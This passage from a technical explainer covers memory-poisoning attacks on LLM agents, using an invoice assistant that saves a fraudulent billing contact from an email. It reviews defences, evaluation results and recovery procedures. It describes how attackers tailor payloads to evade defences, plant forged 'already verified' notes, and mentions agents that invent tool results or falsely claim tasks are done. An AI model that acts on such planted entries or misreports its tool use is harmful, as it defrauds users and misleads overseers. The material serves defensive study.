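The action check is based on where the billing contact came from and what the assistant is about to do with it, so it doesn't have to establish whether the contact is true. Information-flow control, an old idea in computer security, implements this kind of check by attaching labels to data and enforcing rules about where labelled data may go.

CaMeL and FIDES apply information-flow control to LLM agents. CaMeL separates the plan from the data, so text in an email can't change which steps the agent takes. Each value also carries permissions that limit which tools may receive it, and the system can ask the user to confirm an action. FIDES also labels data and can hide a tool's result from the main model. An isolated model may then inspect the result, but it can only reply in a fixed format.

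Within Monday's session, such a system could recognise that the address came from a stranger's email and refuse to send messages to it. Three weeks later, that protection depends on whether the memory kept the label identifying the address's source, as Louck's test of a similar defence showed.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, a later version of the Trojan Hippo study, extend the labels across sessions with four rules:

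- A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry.
- It stays tainted until it ends.
- Every entry saved during a tainted session is tainted.
- The software blocks all outgoing mail in a tainted session.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent can save the payload only after reading the attacker's email, which taints the saved entry. The attack can work later only if the agent retrieves that entry, and retrieving it taints the later session and blocks the outgoing message. The proof assumes that no label gets lost. Das and colleagues exclude both agents that copy tainted content into a clean entry and leaks hidden in the arguments of other tools.

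Taint also spreads. If a tenth of the entries are tainted and each search returns five entries at random, the chance that a session becomes tainted is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Everything the assistant saves in those sessions is tainted too, so the share of tainted entries keeps growing. At 30%, 83% of sessions would be tainted. If the full memory loads at the start of each session, a single tainted entry taints every session. A rule that works well in a single session can therefore block most of an assistant's work after a few months, unless someone can clear individual values.

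### Four defences against Trojan Hippo

Das and colleagues compared these rules, which they call the provable policy, with three simpler defences. One stores only the user's own messages. Another stops all memory writes for the rest of a session once the agent has read the inbox. A third cuts every entry to 80 characters, so that the trigger and the instruction are unlikely to fit in one entry.

The table gives attack success after 100 harmless sessions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro before the slash and GPT-5-mini after it. The attackers optimised their emails against each combination of memory and defence.

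| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Searchable chunks | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| No writes after reading mail | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 80-character limit | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable |
| Provable policy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

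The length limit was the weakest because the attackers could write shorter payloads. It did nothing for Gemini with an explicit list.

Each defence also made some tasks impossible or unreliable. The next table shows the share of harmless tasks that Gemini completed with searchable chunks.

| Task | No defence | Only user's messages | No writes after mail | 80 characters | Provable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
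| Recall a fact the user gave | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall such a fact after a very long history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that read mail | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with text the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using facts saved in a session that read mail | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
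| Reply by combining an email with older facts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A clerk who handles invoices spends much of her day on the reply tasks. Under the provable policy, the assistant couldn't send even a sentence she had dictated, because it had read the email she was answering. Storing only the user's messages interfered much less with these tasks, but with GPT-5-mini it reduced recall of the assistant's own suggestions from 100% to 0%.

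The 100% in the bottom right corner is odd, because that task involves reading an email and sending a reply, so the provable policy should have blocked it. A fault in the code might explain this. *PerMIT* reports a run of the same benchmark on GLM-5 in which the attack succeeded in 10% of cases under the provable policy with two kinds of memory. The paper also reports that the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the software but didn't update the part that the sending tool checks. The logs don't show whether a poisoned memory triggered the messages sent in those cases. The proof covers only the rules, so an auditor still has to test every tool that can bring in outside text.

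### Confirming an exact value

PerMIT avoids a total block by letting the user approve one value at a time. A protected model plans and calls tools but has no access to untrusted memory, which is searched by a separate reader model that has no tools. When the reader finds the false contact, the protected model receives only a handle, which is a reference to the value without its text.

If the protected model tries to send mail to that handle, the software stops at a confirmation gate that shows the exact address, the user's original instruction and the source. If the clerk accepts, the address becomes trusted for that tool. The protected model can't bypass the gate by typing an address itself, because the software compares that address byte for byte with what the user has typed or approved.

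The developers prove two properties and checked them by machine. Each argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user approved for that tool. They also prove that hidden content can't steer the protected model. For two runs that start alike, have the same user input and differ only in untrusted content,

$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \implies Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2).$$

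Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the two runs, $DT$ is everything the gate displayed together with the user's decisions, and $Beh$ is everything the protected model did. An attacker therefore has to get the gate to display something to have any effect on what the model does.

A clerk's approval ties the exact value to the tool, but not to the task, the date or the tool's other arguments. If she approves an account number for a €40 refund, the assistant could later use the same number for a €40,000 payment without asking again. A builder whose assistant handles payments should add the amount and an expiry date to the approval, as Louck's design does.

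In the developers' tests with seven models, no attack succeeded when an LLM decided what the gate accepted. But on the four models also tested with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time. Most of the protection in this trial therefore came from separating the two models, and the gate had few harmful values to catch. The developers list attacks tailored to the gate's LLM as an open question. On the same four models, the gate's LLM wrongly refused 9% to 14% of harmless requests when each model checked its own work, and 8% to 32% when two small Qwen models did the checking.

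PerMIT can also share approvals among users, so that a value needs no further confirmation once enough people have accepted it. In a simulation of 120 users, this cut approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%. The risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, because their approvals were then not independent checks.

### Receipts for completed checks

Attackers can plant false memories that a check has already happened, as in Karamchandani and colleagues' forged notes. A rule that requires a check before payment is useless if such a note can satisfy it, so the software needs evidence of the check from a source the model can't write to.

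*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a way to prove that a tool call took place, designed to catch agents that invent tool results. Each time the agent's software runs a tool, it creates a receipt with the tool's name, fingerprints of the input and output, and the time, and signs it with a key that the model can't access. A false claim that a lookup took place, whether it comes from the model or a planted note, will therefore have no valid receipt.

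In the invoice assistant, the software would accept a stored note that reads "bank details verified" only if it pointed to a valid receipt. The software should also check the receipt's input fingerprint against the current account number, because otherwise an attacker could reuse a genuine receipt from a check on another supplier. The receipt proves that the tool ran and what it returned, but the result could still be wrong. A phone call by the clerk leaves no tool receipt, so she would have to record it through a login that the assistant can't use.

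In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, people can see unverifiable receipts, but these receipts can't promote a memory or authorise an action. The system also records an agent's claim that it has finished a task but ignores that claim when deciding whether the task is complete.

### Whether the main control belongs at the write or the action

The argument for defending the write stage is that keeping a malicious entry out is easier than containing it later. Refusing one entry protects every later session and leaves nothing to spread. The origin of a statement is also clearest when it arrives. Ouyang and Hou point out that once an agent has summarised a malicious text, a filter at retrieval has nothing to detect, because the entry is a genuine summary and looks like any other. Action checks also miss harm that involves no tool, such as a false answer that the clerk acts on. The Trojan Hippo trial also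 supports defending the write stage. Storing only the user's messages cut attack success to 10% or less and, with Gemini and searchable chunks, badly damaged performance on only one type of task.

Checking at the action stage makes sense because nobody can reliably recognise a false statement when it arrives. Karunanidhi's screening missed all 360. A payment, by contrast, has a definite recipient, account and amount, which software can compare with a register. This check works without detecting the attack, and it also covers entries saved before the defences were installed or through a route the builder overlooked.

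For payments and outgoing messages, the case for checking at the action stage is stronger, because a miss there costs money and a plausible notice will sometimes get through any write filter that still lets the assistant learn from mail. But the action check depends on a label saved at the write stage. Without the label from Monday, the software has no basis for flagging the address three weeks later. It is therefore sensible to record a memory's origin when it is written and apply the restrictions that follow from that origin when the assistant acts.

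There is little evidence on combining defences. Das and colleagues tested theirs one at a time. Karunanidhi's experiment ran screening and ranking together, but the screening stopped nothing, so the combination was no better than ranking alone. A second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Torres and colleagues had better results with a strict write policy and a screen at retrieval, both of which took the source into account. Ouyang and Hou suggest running A-MemGuard on top of their signed memory but leave open how much it would add.

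### The false billing contact at each check

Suppose the invoice assistant has all three checks, saves origin labels with its entries, and retrieves both contacts when the clerk asks about the mismatched invoice.

| Check | What the software finds | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The entry belongs to the company and is unaltered, but comes from an outside email | Nothing |
| Agreement | Two addresses for one supplier, each with one origin | Both addresses, with their dates and sources |
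| Action: sending the question | The recipient's address comes from an outside email | The exact address, her request and Monday's message as the source |
| Action: preparing the payment | The account number comes from an outside email and differs from the supplier register | Both account numbers, the amount and the sender of the new details |

The permission check lets the contact through because the assistant may still need it to answer questions. The agreement check warns the clerk, but only because the search returned both entries. If it had returned only the top one, she would have seen nothing until the assistant tried to send its message.

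At that point the software holds the message. If the clerk phones the supplier to check, she refuses the address and never receives the fraudulent bank details. If she is busy and approves the address, the attacker receives the question and replies with a "corrected" account number. The software then stops again, because she approved only an email address for the mail tool, not an account number for the payment tool.

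In this company the clerk approves every payment, with or without the check. Without it, she would see a supplier's name, the expected amount and an account number she has no reason to remember, just after asking for corrected details. The check shows the old account number beside the new one and identifies the email that supplied the new one. To avoid relying on her judgment, the builder can make the payment tool reject any account that isn't in the supplier register, and allow only a colleague who has phoned the supplier to add an account to the register.

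## Removing a poisoned memory and restoring the system

Suppose the company had no check on payments and the clerk approved a transfer to the attacker's account. Six weeks after the false notice arrived, the real packaging supplier phones to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. By then, the assistant has summarised the false billing contact, written to it and saved notes about the reply.

### The recovery procedure

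The order of the steps matters, because a step taken too early can destroy something that a later one needs.

1. Notice the problem and preserve the evidence. The clerk reports the call, and an administrator copies the store, its logs and the original messages before anyone edits them.
2. Stop further writes. The administrator switches off the memory tool, background consolidation and automatic expiry, and holds any payment or message that depends on memory.
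3. Trace the false contact back to Monday's message, then forward to everything the assistant derived from it.
4. Remove the contact and its descendants from every place the assistant can load them from. Move the original email out of the mailbox too, or the assistant may read it and store the contact again.
5. Restore what the attack or the clean-up removed, such as the genuine contact and the rule about phoning suppliers.
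6. Test the repaired memory, and only then allow writes again.

If writes continued during the trace, one more question about the supplier could produce another note that supports the false contact. Automatic expiry could also delete the record of where the contact came from.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define the set of items to remove as

$$Cl(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : Anc(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\}.$$

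$\Phi$ is the set of original items, and $Anc(o)$ contains every earlier item that $o$ was derived from, directly or through other items. In the invoice case, $\Phi$ has to include the attacker's reply with the false bank details as well as Monday's message, because the reply arrived as a new email and no derivation record connects it to that message. The investigator therefore has to check whom the assistant wrote to because of the false contact and add their replies to $\Phi$.

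### Copies that survive a simple deletion

Deleting the visible entry can leave its content in several other places.

| Place | Invoice example | Why the deletion misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Other entries | "Asked the billing contact and received corrected details" | It has its own identifier and doesn't contain the address |
| Summaries | A weekly list of supplier changes | The assistant wrote it before the deletion |
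| Rules and skills | "Use the contact in the latest message" | It names neither the supplier nor the attacker |
| Search indexes | The embedding of the deleted entry | Some indexes only mark an entry as deleted |
| Cached plans | An unfinished job to pay the supplier | The plan already contains the account number |
| Histories and backups | Last night's copy of the store | They lie outside the live memory |

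Ding and colleagues found that common ways of forgetting change only one representation of a record. Ameur and colleagues give an example from Mem0 2.2.1, whose delete function writes the old text into a history table. In their test with three planted secrets, Mem0 deleted three memories and no live memory still mentioned a secret, but all three secrets remained in its files.

Text left in a history table is a serious problem when the aim is to erase a secret. It is less urgent when the aim is to remove a false contact, which can mislead the assistant only if some software loads it again, for example from a backup.

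### What MemCut found after deletion

An assistant that no longer repeats a fact may still have enough information to reconstruct it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret had a direct statement and about eight other messages that supported it indirectly. In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Without that statement, other records still show which firm the company hired, who owns it and who she is married to.

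The researchers asked the model about each secret in two ways, either letting it use the memory system's ordinary search or giving it all the surviving entries linked to the secret. The table gives the share of secrets recovered, as a range over four models. For the more thorough clean-up, a search returned twenty messages, and an LLM chose ten of them to delete also.

| Memory design | Statement deleted: ordinary search | Statement deleted: given the entries | Ten more deleted: ordinary search | Ten more deleted: given the entries |
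|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Whole sessions | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

The main weakness was the search that supplied the candidates. In a smaller test, deleting all twenty candidates instead of ten reduced recovery from the surviving entries by at most 6.5 percentage points. Choosing ten from a pool of sixty reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Much of the evidence mentioned the same people or companies as the deletion request but used little of its wording, so it ranked too low to enter the smaller pool.

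These rates don't estimate how often a false billing contact would survive, because nobody could deduce the attacker's address from ordinary invoices. But they show that a correct answer from the assistant is weak evidence of a successful clean-up. The investigator should also inspect the surviving entries directly, using derivation records rather than a single search to find them.

### Removing a bad skill and its descendants

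In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote new skills after each of five rounds of command-line tasks. The agent kept every skill and had the existing ones in its context window when writing more. Its success rate peaked at 62.3% in round 3, when it had 105 skills, and fell to 50.0% in round 5, when it had 179.

Removing the eight harmful source skills recovered only 1.7 of the lost 12.3 percentage points. Also removing all their descendants raised the total recovery to 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had shaped two later skills for related tasks. Deleting the original left the other two in place, and the agent still failed four of seven related test tasks.

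The more thorough removal depended on knowing which skills were in context when the agent wrote each new skill. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries don't record this. The invoice assistant would need such a record to find a payment procedure that it had based on the attacker's reply.

The faulty skills in this study came from the agent's own mistakes, not from an attacker. The main test had only 50 tasks, with confidence intervals about 30 points wide, so the exact recovery figures are uncertain. Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible and recommend testing each skill before the agent can use it. That seems too strong a word, because restoring a saved copy of the round-3 library should bring back roughly the round-3 result, although the agent would lose every skill it had added since.

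### The cost of thorough deletion

Ameur and colleagues built LinEra, an encryption system that makes an item and all its descendants unreadable without having to find them. The key for each derived entry depends on the keys of all its parents, so once the software destroys its ability to compute one source's key, it can't compute any descendant's key either.

LinEra counts everything in the model's context window as a parent of the entry being written. This includes many items that had no effect on the entry, but it catches every influence that passed through the window. A narrower rule, which selected only the three context items with the most similar embeddings, left the topics of 13 secrets recoverable in the main test.

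In that test, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets. After a request to forget the secrets, someone with every file and the current keys could recover 70 of them under ordinary deletion, 67 if each item had its own independent key, and none under LinEra's broad rule.

The cost depends on how many original messages, or turns, contributed to each memory. If a random share $p$ of turns is forgotten, an entry based on $f$ turns survives with a probability of about

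$$(1-p)^f.$$

If 1% of turns are forgotten, an entry based on four turns has about a 96% chance of surviving ($0.99^4$), while an entry based on 180 turns has about a 16% chance. The table compares two ways of summarising the same conversations. F1 covers only questions whose original evidence survived.

| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns behind an entry | 181.5 | 3.8 |
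| Derived entries erased after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after forgetting 1% and rewriting the lost entries | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting 10% | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| F1 after forgetting 10% and rewriting the lost entries | 27.3 | 31.9 |

The company should summarise a few messages at a time and not feed earlier summaries into later ones. It should also keep the original messages so that it can rebuild the genuine memories that a deletion removes. Summarising in short windows reduces the work of clean-up only if the system also records what each memory was derived from. However, the model copied more secrets word for word with short windows (68 of 71) than with whole sessions (60).

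This advice may not suit existing software. Mem0 passes the last ten messages to its extractor, and in one LinEra test with it, only 3 of 130 memories survived the deletion. All these tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The guarantee also fails if a tool adds memory to the context window without LinEra recording it.

### Restoring the whole memory from a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot from before Monday's message avoids having to trace the entries derived from that message. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole memory after every write. To restore an earlier state, the user can describe it in ordinary language, or an administrator can give its exact version number.

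The researchers let agents process complete histories, rolled the memory back, and asked questions about the earlier state. On one set of conversations, three small models had F1 scores between 31.3% and 38.5% after the rollback. They scored between 19.4% and 28.9% when they searched for relevant old entries without restoring a snapshot, and at most 2.8% when they were only told to ignore later events.

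Choosing a version from a description was much less reliable. Su and colleagues report that the software chose correctly in 20.5% of cases on that set. For a second benchmark, they give 33.4% in the results table and 39.4% in the text. In the invoice case, an administrator should therefore use the write log to find the last version before the false contact and restore it by number.

The restored memory would lack six weeks of genuine supplier updates. ChronoMem also deletes the later versions after a rollback, so the company needs the separate copy made in the first step. If the search index is separate, ChronoMem updates it after restoring the main store but doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. Su and colleagues used ordinary, unpoisoned histories, so their results measure how well the agent returns to an earlier state, not how well it recovers from an attack.

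### Repair along recorded dependencies

Selective repair tries to keep the genuine updates. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from memories already identified as faulty. It follows recorded links to the claims, plans, tool calls, answers and later memories that depended on them. It keeps a claim or plan that also has support from an unaffected source. It deletes the faulty memories, disables anything derived from them that has no other support, and reruns the steps needed to correct the final answer.

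On 150 constructed cases, this method corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when an LLM judged what to repair. It kept all the harmless memories and used 41.8% fewer LLM calls. However, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the LLM judge. On 50 cases adapted from longer task histories, it corrected 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and had a recurrence rate of 5.9%.

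Some of the rules could leave poison active in the invoice assistant. The software keeps a plan if one unaffected source supports any part of it, so a genuine order number might preserve a plan that also contains the false account number. The software disables an unsupported derived memory only if it still contains a number, identifier, date or status term specific to the fault. A derived memory reworded as "use the contact in the latest message" contains none of these, so it could remain active. Wang and colleagues also assume that the agent has logged its dependencies, since a missing link hides everything beyond it.

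### Repair by gradual forgetting

The October 2026 paper *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes DREAM, a repair method that needs neither a diagnosis nor a derivation record. DREAM is modelled on the idea that weakly recalled human memories can fade. It multiplies each entry's similarity score by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and gradually lowers the weights of suspicious entries. In the terms of *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), this is forgetting, which makes an entry less likely to be retrieved, rather than deletion, which changes what is stored.

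To find these entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding $v_i$, giving $\tilde{v}_i$, and calculates

$$R_i = \text{sim}(\tilde{v}_i, v_i) + p_{ret}(\tilde{v}_i) + E_{coh}(\tilde{v}_i).$$

The first term measures how similar the noisy embedding is to the original. The second compares that similarity with the noisy embedding's similarity to the average of the whole store, and the third is calculated from the first. An entry is suspicious if its total is unusually low.

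In the reported tests, DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks by over 95%. It was up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard, the defence that checks retrieved entries for disagreement, and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens. These results depend on the assumption that only a small fraction of the memory is poisoned.

The score is unlikely to identify the false billing contact. The noise has no preferred direction, so if all embeddings have the same length, the first and third terms behave alike for true and false entries. Only an entry's similarity to the store's average could then distinguish them, and a plausible fake supplier notice probably resembles that average about as much as a genuine one. DREAM also slows the decay of entries that have seemed useful in earlier tasks, which could preserve a false contact that answered the assistant's question.

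The main practical differences between the methods are these.

| Method | What it needs | Main risk in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | A snapshot from before the attack | Losing six weeks of genuine updates |
| Dependency-guided repair | A diagnosed fault and complete dependency records | Leaving an unrecorded or reworded descendant active |
| DREAM | A mostly clean store in which poison looks unusual | Leaving the plausible contact at full weight |

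If its logs are complete, the company should probably trace dependencies and repair only the affected memories, because the attack is six weeks old and much of the memory written since then is useful. If the logs have gaps, restoring a snapshot from before the attack is safer. Staff can then pass the later messages, except the attacker's, through the write stage again. This is similar to Lin and colleagues' execution-state unlearning, which restores a clean starting point and replays the remaining steps without the unwanted input. That method assumes the software can reproduce those steps reliably, but an LLM may write different memories the second time.

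### Payments and messages that a rollback cannot undo

None of these repairs recovers the money or recalls the messages sent to the attacker. ChronoMem doesn't undo changes in outside systems. Wang and colleagues warn that rerunning a tool with outside effects is safe only if the software can reset the tool or compensate for the first run. In the invoice case, rerunning the payment step could prepare a second transfer.

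The investigator therefore needs to use the tool logs to list every payment, message and shared entry that depended on the false contact. The clerk asks the bank to try to recover the transfer and tells the supplier what happened. Anyone who runs another agent that copied the contact has to clean that agent's memory separately.

### When a snapshot brings back deleted information

Suppose the clerk asked the assistant, two weeks after the attack, to forget her daughter's physiotherapy appointments. A snapshot from before Monday's message would remove the false contact but bring the appointments back. Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to respect later deletions:

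$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t,t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

Here $M_t$ is the current memory, $M_{t_0}$ is the earlier snapshot, and $L$ selects the live memory that the agent can use. $P_t$ applies the current deletions and access rules to the snapshot. It should also remove permissions that the company has withdrawn since the snapshot, such as those of a temporary worker who has left.

The company has to keep its list of deletions outside the snapshots, using identifiers instead of the deleted text. Encryption is another solution. With LinEra, an old backup may still contain the appointments, but the current keys can't decrypt them. This protection fails if the company also backs up the old keys and restores them with the data.

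### Testing the repaired memory

Lin and colleagues describe MemSecBench, a benchmark that tests poisoning through writing, execution and forgetting. It first confirms that the poison is in memory, then starts two separate tests from that same state. One gives the agent tasks and observes the consequences, while the other tries to repair the memory selectively. Starting from the same state prevents the tasks from changing the memory before the repair test. Lin and colleagues give no results from the benchmark.

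The clerk discovered the attack only after the assistant had acted on it, so a company should add a third test in which the agent carries out the tasks before the repair. By the time of the repair, the memory may contain notes, rules and skills that didn't exist immediately after the write.

Lin and colleagues also describe After-DeleteBench, which compares agents that stored and deleted information with agents that never received it. An auditor can test the invoice assistant the same way, by comparing a version that stored and deleted the false notice with one that never received it. Both versions should do ordinary work for several sessions, including at least one consolidation. The auditor should also check that entries about other suppliers survived. Finally, the auditor should resend the false notice to see whether the assistant stores it again.

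### An acceptance test for the invoice assistant

Lin and colleagues set out five requirements that a company can check before putting the assistant back into service.

| Requirement | Meaning | Test on the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every entry has an authenticated source that was allowed to write it | Send a new contact from an outside address and confirm that the assistant doesn't save it as the clerk's instruction |
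| Visible provenance | An authorised auditor can trace every entry through all its earlier versions to the original source | Start from a weekly summary and find Monday's email |
| Retrieval limited by user | A search returns only entries that the person asking may read | Ask about another branch's supplier from the clerk's account |
| Rollback | The system can restore an earlier memory while keeping later deletions and access rules | Restore the snapshot and confirm that the physiotherapy appointments stay deleted |
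| Verified forgetting | Tests of a deleted item expose it no more often than a limit set beforehand | Search for the attacker's address and everything derived from it after the repair |

The assistant that saved Monday's notice would fail the first two tests because it didn't authenticate the sender or record the message's origin. An assistant that passes the first test could still store a false contact sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox if company policy lets suppliers update their own details by email.

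The formula for verified forgetting is

$$\forall X \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \Pr_{q \sim Q_X}\big[\text{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1\big] \leq \varepsilon.$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of items to forget, $F_X(M_t)$ is the memory after deleting item $X$, and $Q_X$ is the chosen range of test questions. $\text{Expose}_X$ equals 1 if a question reveals the deleted item. The auditor has to fix the limit $\varepsilon$ before testing. For example, to support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 299 independent questions, none of which reveals the item. As a positive control, the same questions should reveal it before the deletion.

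An assistant that remembers almost nothing could pass most of these tests, so Lin and colleagues also require the assistant to do useful work that it couldn't do with its memory switched off. The invoice assistant should still recall which supplier wants order numbers on every message, and save a genuine new billing contact once the clerk has confirmed it.
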